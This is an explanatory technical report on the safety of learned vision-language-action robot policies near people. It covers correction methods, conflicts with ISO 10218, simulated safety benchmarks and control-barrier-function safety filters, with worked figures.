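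Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, applied a similar idea to a VLA model, π\*0.6, in November 2025. The model learned from demonstrations, from its own attempts and from corrections by people who took over remotely. On some of the hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding laundry, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These results reflect all the training data together, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed.

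The operators who took over in these projects had suitable controls and were watching for mistakes. But a worker fastening a panel at a bench may not have a free hand or know how to steer the arm.

### Telling the robot

Speech leaves the worker's hands free and can express things that a push can't. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that their method for learning from pushes doesn't handle preferences about timing, so a worker can't use it to teach the arm to wait. With speech, a worker can also name the feature to correct ("lower", "keep it level") and say how long the correction should last ("just this once"), although a push is better for showing how far the arm should move.

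*Yell At Your Robot*, a 2024 paper by Lucy Xiaoyang Shi and colleagues, describes a system with two learned policies. The upper policy gives short instructions in words based on the scene, and the lower policy turns them into motion. When a person says something like "move a bit to the left", their words replace the upper policy's instruction and the arm responds straight away. The researchers later retrained the upper policy on the recorded corrections, and it made fewer mistakes in tasks such as packing a bag.

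The system can follow only corrections that the lower policy has learned to carry out. If no one trained it on "turn the handle towards me", giving that instruction won't help. Speech recognition can also fail in a noisy factory, so a worker who can say "stop" still needs the stop button.

### Why a correction can come too late

A learned policy that commits to a batch of actions can't respond to a correction until the batch ends. In the box-handover experiment, a batch lasted 0.8 seconds. π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, used batches of the same length on some robot arms, although it could compute a new one in less than a tenth of a second. The delay therefore came mainly from finishing each batch rather than computing the next one.

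An arm moving at 0.24 m/s travels 19 cm in 0.8 seconds. If a worker says "wait" just after a batch begins, the arm could move that far before the policy registers the word, compared with about 5 cm for the stop function. Slow inference lengthens the delay, as with the policy described earlier that needed about five seconds to generate each motion. Such delays could also matter under a new EU rule, covered in a later section, that people must be able to correct certain robots at all times.

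Shorter batches reduce the delay, but successive batches may conflict and make the arm hesitate or jerk. A better solution is to let the correction bypass the policy. The controller beneath the policy can yield to a push within milliseconds, and when the robot recognises the word "wait", it could hold the arm still and discard the remaining actions.

Retraining takes much longer. Until it finishes, the policy stays the same, however often someone corrects it. If the arm offers a screwdriver at the wrong height every two minutes, a worker will make the same correction 240 times in an eight-hour shift before an overnight update can help. The updated policy may also need validating again before anyone uses it near people. For a simple preference, an integrator could store the correction outside the policy, for example as an instruction to hold the tool 10 cm lower. The instruction takes effect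 at once, and an engineer can read or delete it.

### Does a correction generalise too far or too little?

With impedance control, a correction doesn't generalise because its effect ends when the person lets go. Bending the path changes only the nearby part of the motion. In one of Losey and colleagues' simulations, a robot that learned weights avoided a laptop on its own after four corrections, while one that only bent its path needed more corrections.

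Learned weights carry over to other situations. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a person pushes a robot closer to one table, and the robot then moves closer to a second table as well. This helps if the person always wants cups carried low. But if the worker pushes the screwdriver down because a colleague is leaning over the bench, the robot may carry it low all day, past the worker's hands, because it had no feature for the colleague. Bajcsy and colleagues left open how and when a robot should apply what it has learned to a new task.

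It is harder to tell how broadly a retrained VLA model will apply a correction. The model may learn to turn the blade away only for the screwdriver in the recordings, or it may start turning every tool, including those the worker wants the other way round. Either model could succeed on the corrected task, so an engineer would also have to test it with a different screwdriver, with the worker on the other side of the bench, and on handovers that were already right.

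## Where do learned policies conflict with standards written for scripted robots?

An update that teaches the workbench arm to offer the screwdriver lower also changes an application that an integrator has already validated. ISO 10218 relies on predictable behaviour, according to the IET's *Robotics standards and the pathway to deployment*, a British engineering institution's reflections on a 2026 robotics forum. A learned policy is less predictable, which creates six conflicts. Some come from the wording of the standard and others from the way engineers usually apply it, which an integrator has more room to resolve.

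### A program with no instructions to read

The integrator has to validate the task program because it is part of the application. The vocabulary in ISO (2021) already included the program in the robot system.

An engineer can find the line in the scripted handover's program that turns the screwdriver's handle towards the worker. A VLA model instead uses its parameters to assign probabilities to possible actions, given the camera images and the instruction, and nobody can find the handle's orientation by reading those parameters. OpenVLA, an open-source model that *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes, has seven billion of them.

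ISO's definitions also make it unclear who the programmer is. As the OPC Foundation quotes them, a trained person can modify a task program after installation, unlike the maker's control program. A VLA model that only its developer can retrain therefore looks more like a control program, and the worker's request, "hand me the screwdriver", looks like the task program. The worker would then be writing a new task program with each request. If the robot's maker supplies the model, it is also unclear how much of the checking belongs to the maker under Part 1 and how much to the integrator under Part 2.

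The demand for a readable program comes mostly from practice. Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 2's table of verification methods was binding in 2011 and is now only guidance, so an integrator can choose a method that doesn't involve reading code. But the wording still prevents the integrator from leaving the policy out of validation altogether.

### Where to put the measuring instrument

The binding text requires contact forces and pressures to be measured, but Annex N, which describes how to measure the worst cases, is guidance. Hartmann and colleagues note that integrators choose the critical points from experience. This works for the scripted arm because an engineer can watch it carry the panel to the frame and put the instrument where a finger could get trapped.

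A VLA model may take a different route each time, with the elbow higher or lower, and it may pick up an object nobody has measured. If it lifted a 5 kg toolbox instead of its usual 1 kg load, the arm's effective mass would rise from 11 to 15 kg, and its maximum speed when approaching a trapped hand would fall from 0.31 to 0.26 m/s.

One solution is to measure the worst contact that the safety functions allow, whatever the robot usually does. The integrator sets an enforced speed limit and tests the arm at that speed with the heaviest load, the sharpest permitted edge and the pose with the highest effective mass. The results apply to any path, but the arm must move more slowly. The scripted arm can pass the worker's chest at 0.60 m/s and slow to 0.31 m/s only near the frame. An arm that might trap a hand anywhere must stay at 0.31 m/s throughout, so moving the panel half a metre takes 1.6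 seconds instead of about 0.8.

Hartmann and colleagues suggest using digital twins, which are simulated copies of a robot, to find the points where forces are likely to exceed the limits. For a learned policy, an engineer could simulate thousands of handovers and physically measure the worst ones. The simulation would probably find common problems more reliably than rare ones. The integrator can still fulfil the duty to measure, but learned policies conflict with the usual way of choosing which points to measure.

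### Requests that nobody listed

Both parts of ISO 10218 require a risk assessment that follows ISO 12100. The assessor first defines the machine's limits, including its purpose, its users and the space it needs. The assessor then looks for hazards within those limits and considers misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee.

The scripted arm's use is easy to state because it only hands over one type of screwdriver and holds one type of panel. It has no program for any other request. A robot controlled by a VLA model may attempt whatever someone asks, such as passing a craft knife, holding a soldering iron or pushing harder on the panel. Nobody has assessed these requests, and the integrator can't dismiss them as misuse, because it is easy to foresee a worker in a hurry making them.

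This conflict is in the text of the standards, since an assessment can't begin without limits. Nelson Shea adds that the user must receive a handbook explaining the cell's intended use and the limits of its motion. But the conflict arises only if the integrator lets people ask the robot for anything. Zhang and colleagues describe a typical design in which the language-and-vision planner only selects from a set of certified skills. At the workbench, these might be fetching the screwdriver, holding the panel, waiting and returning the tool, and the robot would refuse any other request. An assessor could work through these four skills, but the factory would lose much of the flexibility it wanted from a VLA model. Each skill could still cope with some variation, such as a screwdriver lying at an odd angle.

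### Revalidating after an update

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the risk assessment must cover 22 tasks, including application changes, software integration and reinstallation. With a scripted arm, such changes are easy to locate. If a programmer moves the handover point by 10 cm, comparing the two versions of the program shows which line changed, and an engineer can repeat the measurements at the new point.

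Retraining a VLA model can change billions of parameters at once, and comparing the old and new values doesn't show how the arm's behaviour will change. An update meant to make the arm hold the screwdriver lower might also change how it grips the panel. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* lists continuous learning and fleet-wide deployment among the problems for future research. One release could reach fifty benches overnight, and each is an application with its own validation.

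Under this wording, a new policy counts as a change to the application. In practice, how much retesting this requires depends largely on how the integrator did the original tests. The performance levels of the safety functions stay valid if the update didn't touch them, and the checksum can confirm that the safety settings are unchanged. Contact measurements stay valid if the integrator took them at the enforced speed limit, but not if they were taken at the old policy's usual speed. The integrator has to repeat tests of which way round the arm holds a tool or when it lets go.

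*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) proposes a design that might reduce the retesting. A large controller built on pretrained models interprets the scene. A small safety module then uses a compact summary from the controller, together with safety signals, to choose the final action. Software can prove that the module's actions meet the safety specification for whole regions of its possible inputs. The same analysis shows where engineers may modify the policy.

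In principle, a proof about the module would still hold after the controller was retrained, as long as the module stayed the same. The researchers transferred an indoor navigation policy to a physical robot without retraining it. Navigation is an easier case than a handover, because "don't hit the wall" is much easier to specify than "let go when the worker is ready". Until such proofs cover physical contact, an integrator would do well to freeze the model, give each version its own checksum and release updates a few times a year rather than every night.

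### Failure rates for a neural network

Annex C of Part 2 sets binding minimum performance levels for safety functions. To show that a monitored speed limit reaches PL d, an engineer combines the failure rates of its sensors, logic and switches, and accounts for the faults that self-tests catch. The calculation assumes that parts fail at random, at a rate that can be estimated.

A neural network can also give a wrong answer when all its hardware is working. It tends to repeat the mistake on similar images, so its error rate depends on how often they appear, which can change when the factory fits new lamps. ISO 13849-1 has separate rules for safety software, but they assume that an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* states that AI functions can't yet provide the reliability guarantees that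 safe operation needs.

This doesn't affect the scripted arm, or a VLA model that no safety function depends on. It does affect a learned detector that supplies the distance to the worker for speed and separation monitoring. (A later section covers the documents on AI in safety functions.)

A policy can take on a safety role unintentionally. If the risk assessment relies on the VLA model to keep the screwdriver's tip away from the worker, then holding the tool the right way round is arguably a safety function, and the model would need a performance level. The same argument could apply to a script, but engineers don't usually treat a task program as a safety function, because they can check the grip once and it stays the same. The standards explicitly require a performance level for safety functions, but whether a task counts as one is partly a matter of interpretation. The integrator can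 avoid the problem only if the risk assessment never relies on the policy to prevent an injury.

### Homes and public places

ISO 10218 doesn't cover homes, hospital wards or places open to the public. Part 2 also excludes the hazards of moving around when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform (ISO, 2025). These exclusions are explicit, so reinterpreting the standard won't remove them.

ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal-care robots, does not apply to either version of the workbench arm. It might replace the arm's current standard if the VLA version moved to a kitchen to hand someone a peeler. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robots, notes that the requirements for a kitchen robot depend on its intended use and the hazards identified.

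Cutting the power generally makes an arm bolted to a bench safer, but a humanoid robot balancing on two legs may then fall on someone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* calls this the "fail-passive gap" and reports that industrial humanoids still have no dedicated safety standard.

Amir Sharif, the founder of the robot-safety company 3Laws, argues in Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* that the standards need an overhaul because they are organised around robot cells and fairly bounded operation. Sharif has a commercial interest in an overhaul. The 2025 edition also doesn't require a cell to have a fence. But his complaint is fair for a robot that moves around a house, where nobody has defined a cell to validate.

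### Is a separate safety layer enough?

The most reassuring view is that these conflicts hardly matter, because the safety functions are separate from the policy and any policy may be used with them. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, comes close to this position. It considers AI functions too unreliable to guarantee safety, so it developed a separate architecture for Hitachi to safeguard them. It also developed a process for building AI functions into safety-critical systems. Zhang and colleagues similarly leave contact safety to the control layers beneath the language model.

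There is a good case for this view, because a speed limit works the same way whether a script or a learned policy moves the arm. ISO's introduction to Part 2 allows the safety functions for a collaborative application to be in the robot, in a separate protective device or in both. GlobalSpec's *AI robots in industrial automation* describes a similar approach in international standards work, which would combine safety functions in the robot with others in the surrounding factory.

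Researchers have also built safeguards that do more than stop the arm. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) restricts a policy to actions that keep the arm within a safe region. It was demonstrated with three policies and two types of robot, and it reduced performance less than half as much as the best existing safeguard did. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a monitor for human-robot work, with machine-checked proofs that the monitor prevents unsafe actions from continuing. The monitor has not yet been run on a physical robot.

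However, *X-Safe* is designed to avoid collisions, while in a handover the arm has to approach a hand. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) points out that overcautious stops reduce efficiency, so a factory can't rely on the safety layer to repeatedly make up for a careless policy. *Physical AI* notes that safeguards and policies provide evidence about components, but conformity with a standard depends on the whole system under its operating conditions. The reassuring view is right about speed, force and distance, but the integrator still has to show that the arm can't hurt someone while staying within those limits.

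### Hazards that come from behaviour

An arm could stay within its speed limit and still hand a worker a screwdriver point first. *Physical AI* argues more generally that engineers must state each harm as a requirement they can check. Its examples include crushing a cup, reaching for an object that has since moved, and mixing incompatible cleaning agents. Each has a different cause and needs a different safeguard. Zhang and colleagues call the fit between a robot's actions, its task and its surroundings "semantic safety", and warn against confusing it with contact safety. *HazardArena* (2026) is a benchmark of semantic safety in VLA models.

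ISO 10218 already covers behaviour. It distinguishes a hot bolt from a box of tissues, has a clause on the shape and surfaces of grippers, and applies its pressure limits to a screwdriver's tip. But those limits become impractical if they have to cover every way the arm might hold the tool. The palm's pressure limit restricts the tip to 31 N in a brief impact. By the two-mass model, an arm that might press the tip into a trapped hand would have to approach at no more than 3.4 cm/s, taking about 15 seconds to travel half a metre.

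A better solution is to turn the behaviour into a rule. *Physical AI* describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that finds unsafe commands by examining each controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. At the workbench, an analyst might find that the command to open the gripper is unsafe when the worker isn't holding the screwdriver, and that withholding the command is unsafe when the worker is pulling hard. The integrator could then have a separate controller enforce the rule suggested earlier, to release after a sustained pull along the handle, and sound an alarm if the gripper stays shut too long after such a pull.

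The integrator can also take some decisions away from the policy by covering the tip with a sheath or using the kind of rack described earlier, which makes the arm present the handle.

These measures are practical at a bench with one tool, where an integrator can deal with the hazards one by one. The behavioural objection still applies to a robot that handles any object on request, because the measures would require listing every object and every way to hold it wrongly, which nobody could do.

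### Testing the policy and arguing from the results

An engineer can count the mistakes a learned policy makes even if nobody can read the policy or list its possible mistakes. Those counts can support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. In 2021, Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York published guidance on making such a case for machine-learning components. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) addresses the same task for AI systems. The IET describes continuing validation after deployment, with a monitor that detects falling performance and people who can step in.

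This approach fits the 2025 edition fairly well, because the integrator has to validate the whole application but has some freedom in how to do it. An inspector used to reviewing programs may still be reluctant to accept the approach.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n, so an integrator who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

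To show that the arm offers the screwdriver point first in fewer than one handover in 10,000, the integrator would need to run about 30,000 handovers without that mistake, preferably with a dummy hand in place of a worker's. At 240 handovers a shift, this would take one bench 125 shifts.

Testing on this scale can't replace a performance level. PL d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 3 million hours without a failure, or 1,500 years on a bench that runs 2,000 hours a year. But the speed limit and the other safety functions can keep their conventional evidence, and the tests only need to cover the behaviour those functions don't control.

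The trials also have to resemble real use. Thirty thousand handovers to a right hand in good light would show little about handovers to a left-handed worker in dim light. The count starts again from zero with each new version of the model, unless the integrator can show that the old results still apply. A factory that updated its model every week would need 25 benches, each running five shifts a week, to finish the tests before the next release.

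The integrator has to judge in the risk assessment what mistake rate is acceptable, because statistics can't determine that either. At 240 handovers a shift, one mistake in 10,000 happens about every eight working weeks. That may be tolerable with a blunt screwdriver and an attentive worker, but not with a craft knife.

### What an integrator could still sign

Suppose an integrator has validated the scripted workbench arm and the factory then asks to run it with a VLA model. The integrator can reuse most of the paperwork, but only under certain conditions.

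| Document | Scripted arm | Arm run by a VLA model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-function data (performance level, inputs and outputs, response times) | Yes | Yes, if no safety function depends on the model |
| Separation-distance calculation | Yes | Yes, at the enforced speed limit |
| Contact measurements | Yes, at the worst points on the path | Yes, at the enforced speed limit and with every permitted tool |
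| Risk assessment | Yes | Only with a fixed list of tasks and tools |
| Instruction handbook | Yes | Only with the same list |
| Validation of the whole application | Yes | Only for one version of the model, with safeguards or tests for its behaviour |

Hartmann and colleagues report that, for a force-limited application, the handbook must state the contact areas, the effective masses and the limits for the body. An integrator can supply these for a sheathed screwdriver and a panel, but not for "anything the worker asks for".

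An integrator could reasonably sign all six documents for a system with the sheath, four fixed skills, a frozen model and a good set of handover tests. If the model instead accepts any request and updates itself overnight, the integrator could sign only the safety-function data and the separation-distance calculation.

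## How unsafe are learned policies near people, and how much does a separate safety layer fix?

An integrator who has to vouch for a VLA model needs to know how often such models behave unsafely. Several groups have measured this since late 2025, almost entirely in simulation. Others have tried to reduce the effects of unsafe behaviour by adding a safety filter, a separate layer that checks each commanded action and changes or blocks any that would break a limit.

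### Finishing a task and finishing it safely

The usual tests of VLA models record only whether the robot completed its task. A robot that puts a bowl on a shelf after sweeping a salt shaker off the counter still counts as successful. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescored two of these tests to count what went wrong along the way: LIBERO, which simulates an arm at a table, and RoboCasa-365, which simulates a robot in a kitchen.

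The researchers ran 24 policies on the unchanged tasks and checked every run against up to eight limits. For example, contact force had to stay under 200 N, objects that weren't part of the task could move by at most 5 mm, and a carried object could tilt by at most 15 degrees. Each limit applied only to tasks where it made sense, so the tilt limit was off for sliding a bottle into a wine rack.

| Policy and setting | Tasks completed | Runs within all limits | Completed but unsafe |
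|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, table | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% |
| π0.5, table | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% |
| OpenVLA, table | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| π0.5, kitchen | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, kitchen | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% |

Fifteen of the 18 policies tested at the table completed more than 90 per cent of their tasks, yet each of those 15 broke a limit in 18 to 28 per cent of runs. In the kitchen, each policy committed a violation in 38 to 56 per cent of the tasks it completed. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed the most kitchen tasks but ranked sixth of nine for safety, so a factory choosing a model by success rate could easily pick one of the less safe ones.

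However, a violation can be as minor as pushing a salt shaker 6 mm, so it does not imply an injury. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy broke a limit, which suggests that the violations are partly due to the task or the limit. Moderate changes to the limits left the ranking of the policies largely intact, but the percentages depend on where the researchers set the limits.

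Some of the limits are too lenient for contact with a person. The 200 N limit is a proxy based on ISO/TS 15066, but the clamping limit for the back of the hand is 140 N, so a policy could clamp the back of a worker's hand with 190 N and still pass.

The simulated scenes contained no people. In a test on a real robot arm, the team judged videos against two of the eight kinds of limit and found that 4 of the 26 successful runs were unsafe. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 34 per cent.

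Training can remove some of the unsafe behaviour. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful runs and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe run in each pair over the unsafe one, which began from the same starting position. On one set of table tasks, the share of runs within all limits rose from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent. Training on ordinary success scores could not have taught the model this preference, because both runs in each pair had succeeded.

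### Reaching past a simulated hand

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 75 simulated tasks. In one group of tasks, the robot works with a human stand-in, for instance by bringing it a bowl. In another, it has to reach its target without hitting a hand that is holding an object. Any violation ends the run and counts as a failure.

The team first trained eight VLA models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, so these results are for models that had seen plenty of safe behaviour.

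| Model | Working with a human stand-in | Avoiding a still hand | Avoiding a moving hand | Avoiding an unfamiliar hand pose and object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85% | 55% | 59% | 51% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 75% | 51% | 55% | 50% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68% | 61% | 51% | 43% |
| OpenVLA | 4% | 0% | 21% | 0% |

In most failures, the models hesitated, swung back and forth until time ran out, or got the arm into a position it couldn't leave, rather than colliding with something. In the last column, π0.5 collided in 10 per cent of runs. A conventional motion planner given the exact position of everything succeeded in 87 per cent of runs and never collided, so the tasks were mostly possible.

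Ten times as many demonstrations per task reduced π0.5's collision rate only from 12.7 to 10.0 per cent. On a bench with 240 handovers a shift, a 10 per cent rate would mean 24 collisions. The real number could be lower, because this test puts a hand in the way every time, or higher, because real workers move less predictably than a simulated hand. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation can't fully capture contact, hardware delays or human behaviour.

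### Can a vision-language model see a collision coming?

If a learned policy can't be trusted to avoid people, another model could watch the robot and raise an alarm. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested whether general vision-language models, which interpret images and text but don't control a robot, could do this.

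Researchers simulated 2,940 episodes of a four-legged robot sharing rooms with a person and took short clips of three moments each from them. For one set of 450 clips, a model had to decide whether the robot was safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. For another 450, it had to decide whether either kind of collision was about to happen. The clips that preceded a collision with the person ended 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before contact.

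The scores below run from 0 to 100, and both misses and false alarms lower them. Random guessing would score about 33. A near miss is a clip in which the robot and the person are less than 1.5 m apart but don't collide.

| Who judged, using all camera views | Contact now | Contact coming | False alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 48 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 49 | 70% |
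| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46 | 41 | 34% |
| Human expert | 74 | 75 | 22% |

A worker at a bench is within 1.5 m of the arm all day, so a monitor that raised the alarm in 70 per cent of near misses would keep stopping the job. Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google trained for robotics, gave fewer false alarms but was much worse at recognising that the robot was about to hit the person. Depth images didn't reliably help, because the models failed to turn them into distances from the robot's body.

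The models were current in spring 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the human expert also got about a quarter of the clips wrong, partly because no camera showed the whole robot. A better model would have the same incomplete view, which is a good reason to rely on sensors that measure distance directly.

Wang and colleagues also used 100 clips from real recordings of a mobile robot among walking people. Nobody in the recordings touched the robot, so the question was whether it was within 1 m of someone. GPT-5.5 was right about the present state 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and its distance estimates bore little relation to the measured distances.

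In these three studies, only those 100 clips involved real people. None of the studies can show how often a VLA model would hurt someone. The box-handover experiment described earlier comes closer, because ten people took a box from a robot running a learned policy, but it measured whether the robot let go correctly, not whether it injured anyone.

### How a safety filter works

A common kind of safety filter uses a control barrier function, h(x), which assigns a number to each state x of the robot and its surroundings. The number is positive when the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative when it is unsafe.

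The state changes according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where u is the command to the robot. The term f(x) covers changes that happen whatever the command is, such as the movement of a worker's hand, and g(x)u is the effect of the command. The rate at which h changes therefore also has two parts, L_f h from the first term and L_g h u from the second. (L_f h is the gradient of h multiplied by f, and L_g h is the gradient multiplied by g.) The filter accepts a command only if

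L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −α(h).

Here α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. The robot may then reduce h quickly when it is far from the boundary, but must reduce it more slowly as it gets closer, and may not reduce it at all at the boundary. Under this rule h can't shrink faster than exponentially, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

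Suppose the workbench arm must stay at least 10 cm from the worker's hand. If d is the distance between them in metres, then h = d − 0.1. Let u be the arm's speed towards the hand in m/s, and let γ be 2 per second. While the hand is still, the condition becomes u ≤ 2(d − 0.1), so the arm may approach at up to 0.8 m/s from 50 cm away and up to 0.2 m/s from 20 cm. If the hand is 20 cm away and moving towards the arm at 0.3 m/s, then L_f h = −0.3 and the limit becomes −0.1 m/s, so the arm must back away at 0.1 m/s or faster.

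When the policy's command fails the test, an optimiser looks for the nearest command that passes:

minimise |u − u_policy|² subject to L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −α(h).

Computers solve this type of problem, a quadratic programme, very quickly. With a single condition there is even an explicit answer. If the policy's command passes, the filter leaves it alone. If it fails by an amount e, the filter adds

e (L_g h)ᵀ / |L_g h|²,

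which is the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. For example, the policy might command 0.3 m/s towards a still hand 20 cm away and 0.2 m/s sideways. The filter would cut the approach to 0.2 m/s and leave the sideways motion unchanged.

The guarantee holds only if the arm can carry out the corrected commands. With γ = 10, the filter would let an arm 10 cm from the boundary approach at 1 m/s. The arm would then have to brake at 10 m/s², four times the rate assumed earlier for separation distances. A barrier function for a real arm therefore has to account for stopping distance.

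### A filter built on the separation rule

Parma and colleagues do this in their 2026 controller for the separation-distance rule. Their barrier function is

h = d_min − C,

where C is the 0.25 m allowance and d_min is the smallest gap that would occur if the arm began an emergency stop now. The controller predicts this gap from the person's measured speed and acceleration and updates it 500 times a second. The ordinary rule instead assumes that the person is always approaching at 1.6 m/s.

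The team tried two versions. The first is a simple filter that finds the safe command closest to the planned motion, so the arm may swerve around the person. The second can also slow the arm's progress along its path, and it limits how far each joint may stray from that path. (The printed limit for the first joint is 4.43 radians, or 254 degrees, which would hardly restrict it. The figure is probably in degrees.)

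Each version repeated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 simulated seconds beside the same recorded person.

| Controller | Laps | Average time per lap | Planned points reached | Average distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 41 | 366 s | 100% | stays on the path |
| Simple filter | 994 | 15 s | 63% | 3.8 cm |
| Filter that can also slow down | 789 | 19 s | 93% | 1.4 cm |

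With the simple filter, the arm completed 994 laps but missed more than a third of its points, so it may not be picking up or placing much. The second version is about 19 times as productive as the ordinary rule but misses 7 per cent of its points. That would still be too many for driving screws, though an integrator could make the arm wait at the points that matter.

Unlike the ordinary rule, the new controllers measure how the person is moving and are allowed to leave the path. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

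On a real arm with a live person, the second version again stayed closer to the path, with an average error of 1.1 cm against 2.3 cm. But h sometimes became negative when the person moved quickly, and in some of those moments the arm was still moving towards the person because it couldn't reverse instantly. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing C, which would reduce speed somewhat. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" is true only for a person who moves roughly as the controller predicts.

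The controller is also not a safety function with a performance level. It is a Python program on a desktop processor, and it locates the person with an ordinary stereo camera, cross-checked by a radar sensor. It missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004 per cent of cycles, about once every eight minutes, and then repeated the previous command. That is probably harmless for 2 milliseconds, but a certifier would want to know what happens if the program hangs for a second.

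A factory could run this controller above a certified safety function that stops the arm when someone comes too close. But if the certified function uses the ordinary formula, it will stop the arm about as often as before, and the arm will lose most of the extra laps. The gain depends on certified sensors that measure how fast people are moving.

### Adding a filter to a VLA model

Parma and colleagues' filter corrects a planned path. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attached a safety filter to a VLA model without retraining the model. Their filter, AEGIS, uses a vision-language model to identify the object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the camera image, and depth cameras measure its shape. AEGIS then draws ellipsoids around the object and the gripper, and uses the distance between them as h. The optimisation takes about a third of a millisecond.

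The researchers tested it on 1,600 simulated episodes with everyday objects placed near the target or across the arm's path. The policy was π0.5.

| Result | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 17% | 69% |
| Tasks completed | 58% | 68% |
| Long tasks completed | 54% | 46% |

The filter raised the success rate because the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid or blocked the target. The long tasks were an exception. Hu and colleagues observed that a detour sometimes left the arm in a position that was rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the arm then behaved erratically. Longer tasks may give this more chances to happen.

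The paper proves that the gripper cannot hit an obstacle that the system has correctly identified and fully enclosed in the ellipsoid. In the tests, the arm still hit something in 31 per cent of runs. The system sometimes picked the wrong object or underestimated its size, and sometimes the arm's elbow or forearm hit the obstacle while the gripper avoided it.

Later work addresses these weaknesses separately. *VLPSA* (2026) aims to protect people and objects from the robot's whole body. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) compares a newer filter with AEGIS but takes the obstacles' positions directly from the simulator. This is a fair test of the control method, but it omits the step that failed most often, locating the obstacles.

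Hu and colleagues used stationary obstacles, such as milk cartons, in their tests. They also showed the filter working on a real arm in two tasks, but published videos of those runs instead of collision rates.

### Hazards the filter doesn't know about

The filter calculates h from the position its sensors measure, so missed people and depth errors make it less reliable, just as they do speed and separation monitoring. A system like AEGIS, which tracks one obstacle at a time, is also poorly suited to a workbench, where it would need to track the worker's head and both hands at once.

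It is harder to write a barrier function for the safe handling of a particular object than for distance. A filter that checks only distance treats a cup of hot coffee and an empty cup alike. A filter could also limit the cup's tilt, for example with the barrier function h = 15° − tilt, but only if another component has detected that the cup is full. It would also need a rule for offering the person the handle rather than the hot side.

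Cui and colleagues tested whether two models designed for robots could recognise dangerous requests from a picture and an instruction. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80 per cent of openly malicious requests, and RynnBrain-CoP refused 56 per cent. For requests with a physical hazard, the refusal rates were 40 per cent for RoboBrain2.0 and 72 per cent for RynnBrain-CoP. For those with a subtle trap, they were 20 and 36 per cent. These figures cover only dangerous requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent.

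The two kinds of check also work at different speeds. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* warns that when a situation develops within milliseconds, the delay added by a safeguard can make even a correct decision useless. It would be sensible to check the meaning of a request once, before the arm moves, and distances in every control cycle. The first check could then set limits for the second, such as "keep this cup level". But the first check would miss any later change, for example if someone filled the cup while the arm was waiting.

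Contact adds a different difficulty because a handover requires switching from a distance limit to a force limit. In their survey of safe learning, Zhang and colleagues explain that a single smooth barrier function often stops being valid when contact begins, or when sticking turns to sliding, because the equations of motion change abruptly. The filter then needs several functions and a reliable way to tell which one applies. For the workbench arm, it must detect whether the arm is approaching the worker, sharing the screwdriver or pressing the panel against the frame.

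Finally, a filter that bends the arm's path can mislead the person it protects. Parma and colleagues warn that uncontrolled detours could confuse the operator. The legibility model from earlier gives a rough estimate of the effect. A quarter of the way along the direct path to the worker's right hand, the model gave that hand a probability of 0.69. Shifting the gripper left by 3.8 cm, the average error of Parma and colleagues' simple filter, would lower the probability to 0.55. Shifting it by 1.4 cm, the average error of their second version, would lower it to 0.64. For a handover, slowing down is therefore usually better than swerving.

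### When stopping makes a robot fall

If Parma and colleagues' second controller can't find a safe command, it brakes as hard as it can. This is a reasonable last resort for a fixed arm, but a two-legged robot must keep adjusting its feet and joints to stay upright, so stopping suddenly mid-step can make it fall on someone.

Suppose a 60 kg robot with its centre of mass 1 m above the floor is leaning 5 degrees when its motors lose power. If it topples like an inverted pendulum, its lean will reach 45 degrees in about 0.9 seconds, and it will release nearly 600 joules by the time it hits the floor. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath. By comparison, the workbench arm delivers about half a joule when it hits a free hand at the force limit.

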